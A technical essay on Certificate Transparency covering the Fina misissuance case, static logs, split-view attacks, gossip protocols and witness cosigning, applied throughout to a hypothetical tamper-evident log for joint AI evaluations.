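Nobody reported the problem until 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate was issued, when a post appeared on the forum Hacker News. Two people then reported it through Cloudflare's vulnerability programme, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare's team learned of it from a mailing list on 3 September. On the same day, Zhang (2025) published details of three certificates that were still valid in *Incident Report*. Fina revoked the last of them less than 19 hours after Cloudflare declared an incident.

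Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice, because it operates CT logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about certificates for their names. By its own account, the monitoring failed for three reasons. The system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, its filtering was too weak to separate suspicious certificates from the many that Cloudflare legitimately obtains, and Cloudflare hadn't switched on alerts for all its names because they were so noisy.

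The harm seems to have been small. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service, and Fina revoked several within minutes of issuing them, though one stayed valid for more than three months. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices don't trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Most programs that connect to a service like 1.1.1.1 don't require logging, so the certificates would have worked just as well if Fina hadn't logged them.

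A log is useful for detection only if someone reads it. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, compares a log without monitoring to backups that nobody ever restores. The Fina case shows that the reader must also know what to look for. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Google runs its own monitor to check whether each log that Chrome accepts is available 99% of the time, includes submitted certificates and has consistent trees. The logs holding Fina's certificates could pass all of these checks because they had accurately recorded what Fina submitted.

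Only someone who knew which certificates Cloudflare had ordered could be sure that these were wrong. In a joint evaluation, every reader can see from the plan in event 0 how many runs to expect, but the parties would also need to name someone to compare the log with the plan by a certain date. An evaluation log would at least have fewer entries to check. A thousand evaluations a day with seven events each would produce 7,000 entries, while a busy CT log receives millions.

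### Static logs

Those millions of entries made the original logs expensive. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Aas puts the yearly cloud bill for its older logs at close to seven figures and says that cost has kept other organisations from running logs. The main expense was the relational database. Let's Encrypt had to split its log into separate logs, called shards, for certificates that expire in different periods. Each six-month shard still reached 7 to 10 terabytes. A test log failed when its database hit a 16 TiB limit.

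Readers added to the load. Under the 2013 design, the server computes each proof from the database when a reader asks for it. Almost every answer is different, so storing copies of past answers doesn't help. Monitors that tried to read whole logs overloaded them repeatedly, and fell behind when operators limited the rate of requests.

In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed a different way to publish a log, now known as the Static CT API. The operator writes the tree into files called tiles, each holding up to 256 consecutive hashes from one level of the tree or up to 256 log entries. A full tile never changes, so caches can keep it, and any web server or cheap file storage can deliver it. The reader computes the proofs from the tiles.

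A full tile holds 256 hashes of 32 bytes each, so it takes up 8 KB and covers eight levels of the tree (2^8 = 256). A log with a billion entries has a tree of 30 levels, so four tiles cover the path from an entry to the root. The reader downloads up to 32 KB, plus a few tiles from the unfinished edge of the tree, whereas a ready-made inclusion proof would take 960 bytes. In return for the larger download, the operator does less computation.

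In *Static Certificate Transparency*, the certificate search service MerkleMap disputes the savings. It calculates that storing 20 terabytes in Amazon's database service costs $27,600 a year, and that the whole database should cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000. Aas attributes much of the cost to the large machines needed to serve readers but gives no breakdown that would resolve the dispute, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Files are still clearly cheaper to serve than database queries.

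The static design also changes the promise in an SCT, because a static log normally holds a submission briefly, adds it to the tree in a batch, and only then returns the SCT, which contains the entry's position. The format doesn't guarantee this order, since a log could assign a position, return the SCT and publish the tree afterwards. Google allows this but limits the merge delay of static logs to one minute (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). Sunlight, Valsorda's log software, doesn't use the extra minute, because its developers wanted a log that could never miss a deadline.

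A crash in 2024 showed why the order of steps matters. In the discussion below Valsorda (2024), in *Static CT API v1.0.0-rc.1 and Sunlight v0.3.1*, Adit Sachde, who runs a small static log called Itko, described what had happened:

1. The log wrote a full tile of new entries to disk.
2. The machine ran out of memory, and the operating system stopped the program before it had written the new checkpoint.
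3. A reader fetched the tile anyway, and a cache kept a copy.
4. The log restarted from its last signed checkpoint and forgot the unfinished batch.
5. It then wrote a different tile in the same place, while the cache went on serving the old one.

Ayer noticed that the cached tile did not match the hashes. Itko returns SCTs only after writing the checkpoint, so nobody held an SCT for the lost entries and no inclusion promise was broken. An enclave that waits for the checkpoint before starting a run gets the same protection from an ordinary crash. Sunlight had already moved to a two-step procedure in which the log never has to rewrite a tile that readers can see.

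### The older logs in 2026

Google introduced static logs cautiously. From March 2025, Chrome counted their SCTs only if the certificate also had at least one SCT from a log of the 2013 type. DeBlasio (2025, *Discussion*) explains that several new logs might fail at once and that some monitors could not yet read them. The first worry was sensible, since IPng Networks' Halloumi log, which ran on new software from Google, lost a shard to a bug 15 days after its start. By November 2025, three operators had static logs that Chrome accepted, and DeBlasio proposed dropping the requirement for an SCT from a 2013-type log. Chrome's policy no longer includes it.

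Let's Encrypt has already stopped using the older design. It scheduled its last logs of that type, called Oak, to stop accepting entries in the first week of December 2025 (McPherrin, 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*). Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Let's Encrypt Willow2025h1b* lists both 2026 Oak shards as retired.

Let's Encrypt had switched its preference to static logs on 27 March, but in the spring of 2026 most other large CAs, including Google's own, Sectigo, GoDaddy and DigiCert, still relied mainly on the older logs. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) presents a site that counts the SCTs in new certificates each day. An AI model wrote the site's code and Valsorda had not reviewed it, but staff at Google's CA and Sectigo gave replies consistent with its figures for their CAs. Google's CA expected to begin using static logs in the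 second half of 2026. A Sectigo engineer noted that Apple still required one SCT from an older log.

In the same discussion, John Schanck of Mozilla reported that Mozilla's system for tracking revoked certificates had difficulty keeping up with several of the older logs. Certificates recorded only in those logs reached the system late or not at all.

The *Tuscolo CT log* page of Geomys, one of the log operators, showed 1,466,425,706 entries in five static shards on 1 November 2026, and 14,510,151 new entries in the previous 24 hours. That is about 168 per second, roughly a tenth of the rate that Crosby and Wallach's prototype reached on one processor core in 2009. The five shards took up 1.22 TiB, or a little over 900 bytes per entry. There are fewer certificates than entries because a CA may log both the precertificate and the final certificate, and others can submit copies.

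In the five minutes before that count, 2,833 clients read the Geomys logs at a combined 1.4 gigabits per second. They included Cert Spotter, crt.sh and Mozilla's revocation system. Many people now collect the entries. This is necessary for finding a wrong certificate but, as Cloudflare learned, it doesn't ensure that anyone is looking for one.

SCTs may eventually disappear. Each SCT in a certificate includes a signature, and signatures that resist quantum computers are much larger than current ones. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to address this alongside a new working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The proposed replacement, Merkle Tree Certificates, builds the log into the issuing process, so a certificate can carry proof that it was logged instead of promises to log it. Google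 plans to start with existing CT log operators and later create a separate list of trusted CAs for these certificates alone, according to SecurityBrief.

### Names that became public

A public log discloses everything in its entries. A certificate lists the names it is valid for, and some of these belong to machines that the owner never meant to advertise. After Zhang's report on Fina, other readers searched the CA's remaining certificates and found three with private network addresses, such as 10.1.134.20, and one for machines called "finadok" and "spoint2013". The second name suggests a 2013 version of Microsoft's SharePoint, which would help an intruder choose an attack.

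Since June 2026, owners have had fewer ways to keep certificates out of the logs. Until then, a CA could leave a certificate out at the customer's request, and it would still work outside browsers that enforce CT. Google's rules now require CAs to log every publicly trusted website certificate, with a deadline of 15 June 2026. DigiCert ended its opt-out two weeks before the deadline, including for test certificates.

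Engineers working on the second version of the protocol had drafted a remedy. A CA would replace the private part of a name with a placeholder, so that "payroll.example.com" would appear in the log as "?.example.com". Laurie and colleagues published that version in December 2021 without the redaction scheme.

Redaction conflicted with the log's purpose. The owner of example.com, seeing an unfamiliar entry for "?.example.com", cannot tell whether a colleague ordered a certificate for the payroll server or an attacker obtained one for the login page. To find out, the owner has to ask the CA, the party the log is supposed to keep in check. Redaction also makes it harder for outsiders to help find errors. Zhang and the readers who found the private addresses did not work for the owners of those names, and they could spot the errors only because the names were legible.

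Redaction would also have complicated the browser's check. The signature on an SCT covers the contents of the logged precertificate, so a browser holding the full certificate would have to reconstruct the redacted version before verifying the signature. Site owners who want to keep hostnames private have had to use other means. A certificate for "*.example.com" covers every name directly under example.com without listing them, but one key then works for all of them. An organisation can also run a private CA for its internal machines, since Chrome's logging rule applies only to publicly trusted certificates.

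Replacing each name with its hash wouldn't solve the problem either, because host names are nearly as easy to guess as a score hashed without a salt. Valsorda solved the same problem in a public log of email addresses and encryption keys by using a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. Someone who knows an address asks the server for its hash and a proof that the hash is correct, then searches the log for that hash. Someone who has only the log can't test a guess without asking the server.

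The method suits Valsorda's log because one operator holds the key and answers every query. In CT, many independent CAs and log operators would have to share that role, and outsiders still couldn't browse the names for mistakes. An evaluation log is closer to Valsorda's case, since few people need to recognise an entry and the parties can give them the means to do so in advance.

Valsorda's log stores only the hash of each encryption key, and the server keeps the key in a database. The same precaution applies to evaluations, because nobody can delete a log entry and an abort entry with a free-text explanation could permanently expose a secret prompt. The server must save the original before it logs the hash, because a monitor cannot tell whether the operator lost a missing original by accident or is refusing to show it.

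## Split views and gossip, 2002 to 2022

An inclusion proof shows that a log's tree contains a given entry, and a consistency proof shows that a later version of the tree only added to an earlier one. Neither shows whether the operator has given someone else a different tree. *Transparency Logs*, a transparency.dev guide for people who build on logs, lists checking that all users see the same entries separately from checking inclusion and consistency. It warns that people easily believe they have verified a log after doing only some of these checks.

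### Two trees for one evaluation

In the earlier example, the operator could not drop the aborted run because the regulator had saved a checkpoint that covered it. An operator can avoid this by signing one tree for the evaluator and showing the regulator a different signed tree, which differs from the second entry onwards. In this version of the example, each start entry contains the new enclave's public key but no run number, so readers number the runs by their order in the log.

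| Position | Tree for the evaluator | Tree for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plan registered | Plan registered |
| 1 | Run 1 started | Run 1 started |
| 2 | Run 1 closed without a result | Run 1 finished |
| 3 | Run 2 started | Release authorised |
| 4 | Run 2 finished | Evaluation closed |
| 5 | Release authorised | |
| 6 | Evaluation closed | |

The regulator's "run 1 started" is actually the start entry of the second launch, so its public key matches the signature on the result. The operator computes the root of these five entries and signs it together with the tree size, 5. If the regulator asks for proof that "run 1 finished" is in the log, the operator sends three hashes, which the regulator can combine with the entry to compute the signed root. If the regulator saved a checkpoint for size 2 from the same tree, two hashes prove that entries have only been added since. The evaluator's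 proofs are equally valid in the seven-entry tree.

The regulator and the evaluator may not notice a split view immediately when they compare checkpoints, because a log that had five entries yesterday can have seven today. They have to ask for a consistency proof from size 5 to size 7, which the operator cannot produce if the views have split. Two different roots for the same size would obviously contradict each other, but the operator can avoid signing any size twice. In a log shared by many evaluations, it could sign only even sizes for the regulator and only odd sizes for everyone else.

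In CT, the victim of this attack is a website's visitor. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a government that intercepts its citizens' connections with a false certificate. If the government also controls the log, it can include the certificate only in the tree that those citizens' browsers see, and the website's owner will never find it.

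### Fork consistency

In *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, Mazières and Shasha (2002) studied the same problem for people who share files on a server they don't trust, and defined a guarantee called fork consistency. Under this guarantee, if the server hides one user's change from another, those two users will never again see each other's changes. They can easily detect this once they communicate.

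This work led to SUNDR, a file system that Li, Krohn and colleagues built and tested in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (2004). In the simplest version they describe, the server keeps a list of every read and write. Before each new operation, a user checks that their own previous operation is still in the list, then signs the new operation together with the whole history before it. If the server hides Alice's latest change from Bob, Bob signs a history without the change, while Alice has signed one with it. Neither history is a continuation of the other, and each user's software accepts only continuations of that user's own history. From then on, the server can't show either user the other's new operations without being detected.

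Sending the whole history would take too much bandwidth, so the finished system uses counters. Every signed statement lists how many operations its author has seen from each user. After the fork, Alice's statement lists three operations by Alice and one by Bob, and Bob's lists two by Alice and two by Bob. Alice's statement has the higher count for Alice and Bob's has the higher count for Bob, which cannot happen if both users saw the same history, so anyone who obtains both statements can detect the fork.

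A log operator faces the same choice when a reader saves checkpoints. Once the regulator has accepted the five-entry checkpoint, it will reject any tree that does not extend it. The operator must maintain the false tree for as long as the regulator reads the log, and copy every later evaluation into it. This takes little computation, only more hashes and signatures. The main risk to the operator is that the regulator may compare checkpoints with someone who has the other tree.

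Li and colleagues call fork consistency the strongest guarantee possible without a trusted party online. If Alice changes a file and disconnects, and Bob connects later without knowing whether she was there, the server can discard her change. Similarly, if a regulator first opens an evaluation's log after the parties have left, the server can discard their entries without the regulator knowing.

They suggest that a trusted machine could update one small file every five seconds. Users who see its updates would know that the server could have separated them only within the last five seconds. They also suggest that users could exchange their latest operations directly, and that those who fear a deliberate interruption could stop using the files whenever they lose contact.

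### Gossip through websites

The 2013 specification for Certificate Transparency left the comparison of checkpoints to a gossip protocol that nobody had yet designed. In *The Trouble with Certificate Transparency*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, Greg (2014) complained that gossip was essential for detecting split-view attacks and that he had been waiting for the details since May.

Browsers cannot easily gossip with each other because they have no standard way to communicate and home routers and firewalls often make them unreachable (Treitz, 2026, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*). The four proposals therefore use websites as go-betweens. Three come from *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and the fourth comes from Chuat and colleagues.

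| Design | What the browser sends | Who receives it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCT feedback | The SCTs and certificates it got from a website | The same website, which passes them to auditors | The website learns little that its cookies don't already show. Auditors learn which certificates visitors saw, but not who the visitors were |
| Checkpoint pooling ("STH pollination") | Recent checkpoints | Any participating website, which returns checkpoints from other visitors | That the browser gossips, and which software it probably is. A rare checkpoint can identify the visitor |
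| Trusted auditor | SCTs, certificates and checkpoints | One auditor that the user chooses | Part or all of the user's browsing history |
| Chuat and colleagues | One checkpoint, or two with a consistency proof between them | Any participating website, which replies in kind | Much the same as in checkpoint pooling |

Sharing SCTs creates a privacy problem because each SCT belongs to one certificate and so reveals which website the user visited. A checkpoint reveals much less, since everybody should receive the same ones, but it doesn't show whether a particular certificate is in the log unless the browser also obtains an inclusion proof.

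**SCT feedback** works only if the interception eventually ends, because the browser stores what it received during the attack and hands it over the next time it reaches the real website. A reviewer of an earlier version wrote in *AD Review* that a browser would link a user's two locations if it received an SCT in one and sent it back from the other without the user revisiting the site. The 2018 version forbids sending feedback in the background. It cannot make websites install the software, and Nordberg and colleagues expected some not to. If feedback were the only defence, an attacker could target visitors to those sites with no risk of detection.

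**Checkpoint pooling** works even if only a minority of websites take part. However, a log, or a website working with it, could track a visitor by giving them a checkpoint that nobody else has and recognising it elsewhere. Browsers are therefore supposed to ignore checkpoints older than 14 days, and all checkpoints from logs that issue more than one per hour. This leaves at most 336 checkpoints per log, but two cooperating websites could still try to track a visitor if one gave them a few of the older, less common checkpoints and the other looked for that combination. An evaluation log needs checkpoints far more often than once an hour, but its readers know each other and don't need to be anonymous.

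Pooling also raises a privacy problem at the start, because the browser needs an inclusion proof to connect a certificate to a checkpoint, and asking the log for one reveals which site the user is visiting. Nordberg and colleagues suggested sending the request through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into addresses, or through an anonymity network. DNS requests travel unencrypted, so the group expected some browsers to leave this feature off.

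They expected the **trusted auditor** to be the rarest arrangement, because it requires the user's informed consent. It suits web crawlers, which have no user to protect, and companies that already inspect their own network traffic.

Chuat and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the CT specifications, focused on the overhead of gossip. They observed that a participant needs to keep only its newest checkpoint, because once it has checked that a larger tree extends a smaller one, the larger checkpoint will expose any contradiction that the smaller one would have. They simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of web users, about 2.5 million people, taking part.

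When browsers and websites exchanged single checkpoints, they had to ask the log for consistency proofs so often that gossip added 8.58 log connections for every 100 secure connections. Sending the proof with the checkpoints cut this to about 0.006. On average, 70% of participating browsers then held a checkpoint from the last 24 hours, or 64% if google.com was the only participating website. Chuat and colleagues concede that the spread of checkpoints does not directly measure how well gossip detects attacks.

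An attacker who controls a user's connection can also block gossip. Nordberg and colleagues put the messages inside ordinary encrypted web traffic so that blocking them would disrupt normal browsing, but a blocked message still cannot be told apart from a network failure. An attacker can also try to make a browser send its evidence only to websites the attacker runs, until the browser deletes the evidence to save space. The log can return an error for any request that might expose it.

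Chuat and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of report. Two contradictory signed checkpoints are conclusive evidence, and anyone who receives them can stop trusting the log. A missing consistency proof justifies only a warning, which each recipient has to confirm by asking the log again.

None of this came into general use. The IETF's page for *Gossiping in CT* lists the draft as expired. Treitz reports that a web header that once carried such messages is now deprecated. He also reports that, for privacy and efficiency reasons, no major browser he examined fetches inclusion proofs. Without those proofs, browsers have no checkpoints tied to the certificates they accept, so pooling checkpoints would protect them very little.

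### What the proofs assume

Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure logging schemes and Certificate Transparency*, defined security properties for logs and proved that Certificate Transparency has them. The proofs assume collision resistance, meaning that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The proof for one property also assumes that nobody can forge signatures.

In *Transparency Overlays and Applications*, Chase and Meiklejohn (2016) designed a more general layer that adds provable transparency to an existing system. They built it from a signature scheme and a commitment to a list that can grow, and applied it to Certificate Transparency (CT) and Bitcoin.

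Collision resistance prevents an operator from reconciling two conflicting trees, and unforgeable signatures prevent anyone else from framing the operator with a checkpoint it never signed. Neither property gets checkpoints from one reader to another, so detecting a split view always requires the further assumption that conflicting checkpoints reach someone honest.

Treitz made such assumptions explicit in a computer-checked model. Log operators in the model can keep several trees, and the attacker may control CAs, logs or monitors. The model treats cryptography as perfect, so it tests the protocol but not the hash functions. Treitz mainly used it to check whether, after a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence identifies everyone responsible and nobody else.

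| Checks in place | Who must be honest to identify a dishonest CA | Who must be honest to identify an operator that hides entries |
|---|---|---|
| CT without extra checks | Monitor and log operators | Not possible |
| Browsers send checkpoints to a monitor | Monitor and log operators | Monitor |
| Browsers send SCTs and certificates to a monitor | Monitor | Monitor |

Sending checkpoints to a monitor exposes the operator but not the CA, because the monitor never sees the certificate. A dishonest operator can give a browser a valid inclusion proof and then show the monitor a tree without the certificate. The monitor finds that the two trees conflict, but cannot tell whether the missing certificate was false. Likewise, two conflicting checkpoints from an evaluation log prove that the operator split the log, but not that anyone hid an aborted run.

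The results also depend on assumptions about communication. Treitz assumes that the browser reaches the monitor directly, that it has already checked the inclusion proof itself, and that enough browsers take part. Readers also need an authenticated connection to the log. Otherwise a network attacker could replay an old answer from an honest log, making it look as if the log had dropped an entry.

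### Chrome's audits

Chrome uses a reduced form of the method in the last row of the table. Users can opt in to having Chrome send Google a random selection of the SCTs and certificates they encounter, and a monitor run by Google checks whether the logs contain those certificates. Treitz's comparison of major browsers confirmed this practice only in Chrome. Firefox and Safari did not do it, and he found no information for Edge or Brave.

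The sampling makes a large attack much easier to catch than a small one, such as an attack on one person for an afternoon. If Chrome audits each certificate with probability p, and n false certificates reach users who have opted in, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a hypothetical rate of one audit per 10,000 certificates, that chance is 0.1% when n is 10 and 63% when n is 10,000.

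Users who don't opt in get no direct protection. The audit also depends on Google acting on the reports it receives, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google ignored a report or never got one. Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 would have passed the audit because they were in the logs.

Some split views would also pass the audit, because Google's monitor checks SCTs only against the tree it sees. If an operator includes a false certificate in Google's tree but omits it from the tree shown to the website owner's monitor, the audit succeeds and the owner doesn't find the certificate. Only comparing the two monitors' checkpoints would expose this.

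Treitz concludes that the system still relies on trust in the logs. The browsers he surveyed accept logs from only seven or eight operators and usually require SCTs from two, so two colluding operators could hide a certificate. He also tested an extension in which the monitor signs a receipt for each client. With these receipts, the evidence can also identify a dishonest monitor, but nobody has developed the idea into a full proposal.

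### Two parties and a later judge

Gossip is much easier in a joint evaluation than on the web because the developer and the evaluator know each other and already have a way to communicate. Each can fetch a checkpoint after every event and send it to the other. A checkpoint contains a size, a 32-byte root and a signature, roughly 100 bytes in total. The parties compare the roots if the sizes match and request a consistency proof if they don't.

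Privacy is not an obstacle to gossip between the parties to a joint evaluation, because both already know that the evaluation is taking place. Blocked messages are also less of a problem than they are for browsers, which would be unusable if they refused to load pages whenever gossip failed. If a checkpoint fails to arrive, the parties can refuse to continue, as SUNDR's users can when they lose contact.

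A regulator or court that examines the record a year later needs more than these exchanges. Suppose the evaluator presents a signed checkpoint for size 7 and the developer presents one for size 5. The court can ask the operator for a consistency proof, but the operator may claim that the data is gone, and the missing proof would not establish that the checkpoints conflict. If the evaluator kept the seven leaf hashes, the court can check this itself. It first confirms that the hashes give the signed root for size 7, then computes the root of the first five. If that root differs from the signed root for size 5, the operator has signed two conflicting trees.

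The judge still has to find out which tree is accurate. Receipts would help, because a developer that had countersigned every checkpoint the evaluator sent it could not later claim to have seen only the five-entry tree.

All of this fails if the developer and the evaluator both prefer the shorter record. Both know about the aborted run, but the judge learns nothing from their private exchange unless one of them discloses it. The judge was not present and has no earlier checkpoint of its own, so it needs one that an outsider saved while the evaluation was still running. The outsider could be a witness, which checks each new checkpoint against the last one it saw and adds its own signature.

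## Witnesses that cosign the log, 2016 to 2026

Gossip can expose a split view only after a reader has accepted the false tree, and only if the conflicting checkpoints reach someone who compares them. Witnesses compare checkpoints before readers accept them, and readers reject any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures.

### Collective signing

Syta, Tamas and colleagues developed this approach in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) and presented it at a major security conference in 2016. They designed it for any service whose signed statements others rely on, such as a certificate authority, a time server or a log. The service publishes its witnesses' public keys alongside its own, and each client decides how many witness signatures it requires.

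To use a stolen service key in secret, an attacker must then also steal the keys of enough witnesses. Otherwise, the attacker must submit the false statement to honest witnesses, who can make it public. The client checks the signatures without contacting anyone, so this protection, unlike gossip, works even if the attacker controls the client's internet connection.

Before signing a log record, witnesses can check that it has the next number in the sequence and contains the previous record's hash. They don't need to know whether the statement in the record is true.

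Syta and colleagues wanted thousands of witnesses. Collecting a separate signature from each became impractical beyond about 256, so their protocol, CoSi, combines them into one. It uses a public number G for which nobody knows a practical way to work out x from G^x:

1. Each witness i has a secret key x_i and publishes X_i = G^(x_i). The product of all the public keys is X.
2. To sign a statement S, each witness picks a new random number v_i and sends V_i = G^(v_i) to the service, which multiplies these values to get V.
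3. The service computes the hash c = H(V ‖ S) and sends it to the witnesses.
4. Each witness replies with r_i = v_i − c·x_i, and the service adds the replies to get r.

The signature is the pair (c, r). A client calculates G^r · X^c, which equals V because the terms containing c cancel out, and checks that H(V ‖ S) equals c. With nearly all witnesses present, the signature takes less than 100 bytes. If some are offline, the service lists them and the client leaves their keys out of X. Every witness must first prove that it knows its own secret key. Otherwise, a dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's and produce signatures that appear to include that witness.

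In a test with 8,192 witnesses and a simulated round trip of 200 milliseconds between any two of them, signing took just over two seconds on average. The witnesses were programs sharing at most 32 physical machines, so dedicated servers would probably be faster. Syta and colleagues also added CoSi to Google's Certificate Transparency log software in about 315 lines of code. They noted that browsers wouldn't benefit directly, because browsers check SCTs, not checkpoints.

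CoSi has two drawbacks. The service must reach its witnesses every time it signs, and it cannot let everyone be a witness, because an attacker could join under many false names. Anyone can take part in gossip, so Syta and colleagues saw cosigning as a complement to it.

### Sigsum

The Sigsum project logs signed checksums so that a software publisher can notice if someone else uses its signing key. Its first design built witness cosigning into the log but dropped the combined signature, so each witness signs separately. Syta and colleagues considered separate signatures practical for tens of witnesses and perhaps a few hundred.

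In CoSi, the service defines the group of witnesses, whereas a Sigsum log can accept cosignatures from almost any witness and let users decide which ones to trust. A Sigsum log issues no promises of future inclusion. The publisher waits for an inclusion proof and a cosigned checkpoint, then distributes both with the software, and the user's computer verifies them offline.

In that early design, witnesses fetched new checkpoints at least once a minute and refused any that were more than five minutes old. A publisher might have to wait five to ten minutes for a cosigned checkpoint. That delay is acceptable for a software release but tedious for an evaluation that has to wait before every run.

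### The witness protocol step by step

Current witnesses use a faster protocol, in which the log contacts the witness. C2SP, a community project that publishes cryptographic specifications, describes it in *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*. Suppose a witness last cosigned the evaluation log at size 3, just after the first run was aborted, and the log now has all seven events. The log sends the witness three things:

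- the old size, 3;
- the consistency proof from size 3 to size 7, which consists of the four hashes c, d, g and l from the earlier example;
- the new checkpoint, with the log's name, the size 7, the root and the log's signature.

The witness then does the following:

1. It looks up the log by name and verifies the signature with the public key it has on file. It rejects logs it doesn't know.
2. It compares the old size with the size it last cosigned for this log. If they differ, it replies with its own figure, and the log can try again with a proof from there.
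3. It checks the proof against the root in its own records. If the old and new sizes are equal, there is nothing to prove, but the two roots must be identical.
4. It saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
5. It signs the checkpoint together with the current time and returns this cosignature to the log.

The log attaches the cosignature to its checkpoint and gives both to readers. The witness never receives the log's entries and needs to store only one checkpoint per log.

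The witness must save the checkpoint before it replies, and it must not process another request between the check and the save. Suppose its saved checkpoint is at size 3 and two requests arrive together, for sizes 5 and 7. The witness checks both against size 3, saves size 7 and then overwrites it with size 5. Its saved checkpoint no longer covers the last two entries it cosigned, "release authorised" and "evaluation closed". The operator could replace them with a third run and get a valid cosignature for the altered log.

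Valsorda, who used the protocol for his public log of encryption keys, reports that contacting several witnesses at once adds less than a second. An enclave that waited for cosignatures after each of the seven events would therefore take only a few seconds longer.

### What a cosignature does not assert

*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, another C2SP specification, defines a cosignature as a witness's statement that, at the time given, the checkpoint described the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for that log. The statement does not cover whether the entries are true or complete, or any extra lines that the log adds to the checkpoint below the root. Cosigning would not protect a score or a count of runs that an operator put in those lines, so this information belongs in an entry.

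A single cosignature also doesn't verify the log's history. Niels Möller of the Sigsum project pointed out on its mailing list that a reader with one cosignature has to assume it is the witness's first for that log. A witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with a log's first one, so it accepts the first with an empty proof. The operator of an evaluation log could therefore make two attempts at an evaluation, record only the second in a five-entry log, and then contact the witness for the first time.

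Two cosignatures from the same witness are stronger evidence than one, because they show that the log's larger tree still contains everything in the smaller one. Anyone relying on an evaluation should therefore ask for a cosigned checkpoint that covers only event 0, dated before the first run, and another for the start of each run. In a follow-up message, Möller concluded that a cosignature mainly shows that a log has published an entry in a way that is hard to undo.

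Witness operators can promise more than the standard statement, such as keeping a full copy of the log, which would guard against database failures.

### How many cosignatures are enough

In Sigsum's design, a log is secure if monitors can discover every entry that a user's software would accept. Whether witnesses achieve this depends on how many cosignatures the software and the monitors each require.

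Suppose there are n witnesses and f of them are dishonest, meaning that they will sign anything the operator sends. The operator wants to show readers one tree and monitors another. Readers require r cosignatures and monitors require m. Both groups of signers come from the same n witnesses, so at least r + m − n witnesses must have signed both trees. If that number is greater than f, at least one of them is honest, and an honest witness signs both only if one tree extends the other. A split view is therefore impossible if

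r + m > n + f.

If the condition doesn't hold, meaning r + m is at most n + f, the attack works. The f dishonest witnesses sign both trees, and there are enough honest witnesses for the operator to show one tree to r − f of them and the other tree to m − f others.

If all ten witnesses are honest and readers require three cosignatures, monitors must require at least eight, because the two numbers must add up to more than ten. If monitors accepted seven, the operator could show one tree to three witnesses and a different tree to the other seven, and no witness would notice. If two of the ten are dishonest, the two numbers must add up to more than twelve, so monitors need all ten cosignatures. Either dishonest witness could then leave the monitors without a valid checkpoint by refusing to sign.

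| Readers require | Monitors require | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that monitors can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Fails even if all are honest | 3 |
| 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 |

The last row matches a rule that Syta and colleagues took from research on fault-tolerant systems. Under that rule, if f of the 3f + 1 witnesses are dishonest, every reader should require 2f + 1 cosignatures.

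A low threshold for readers lets the log keep working when many witnesses are offline. Valsorda mentions three of ten as an option for operators with strict uptime requirements, and notes that monitors would then need cosignatures from eight of the ten. In a Hacker News discussion of his article, the commenter agwa raised the same requirement and objected that no specification explained how monitors would get those cosignatures. The witness protocol lists the problem as unsolved. The log could collect extra cosignatures in the background, or witnesses could deal with monitors directly.

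The objection matters less for a joint evaluation, which can set the same high threshold for everyone. The drawback is that no run can start while too many witnesses are offline, which means four or more if the threshold is seven out of ten.

The operator's own witnesses count towards f. Valsorda's key log accepts a checkpoint with cosignatures from two of three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, which also runs the log. If Geomys were dishonest, f would be 1, and 2 + 2 is not greater than 3 + 1. Geomys could cosign both the readers' tree and the monitors' tree, then get Google's cosignature on the first and Mullvad's on the second, so that each tree had the two it needed. Nothing suggests that Geomys has done this, and requiring cosignatures from both outside witnesses would prevent it. A developer or evaluator that runs an evaluation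 log should likewise not count its own witness towards the required cosignatures.

### Old checkpoints

Agwa's other objection was that the monitoring program for Valsorda's log accepted checkpoints of any age. An operator could give readers the checkpoint for size 7 and keep giving monitors the one for size 2, hiding the last five events from the monitors. The smaller tree is an earlier state of the larger one, so the trees don't conflict and the quorum condition cannot prevent this.

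Valsorda fixed this with about 15 lines of code that check how old the cosignatures are. An honest witness that cosigned a tree of size 7 at noon will not cosign one of size 2 at one o'clock, so a recent cosignature from it rules out a much older tree. A monitor has to apply the age limit to every cosignature it counts, because a single recent one could come from a dishonest witness.

As in Certificate Transparency, the log must renew its checkpoint even when it has no new entries. Valsorda's log requests new cosignatures once a day, so a monitor can be about a day behind.

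### Witnesses in 2026

Witnesses are cheap to run because they store little data, and several organisations offer them free. The Witness Network, a public project, keeps open lists of logs that participating witnesses load automatically. Valsorda added his log with a three-line entry, and several witnesses then accepted it.

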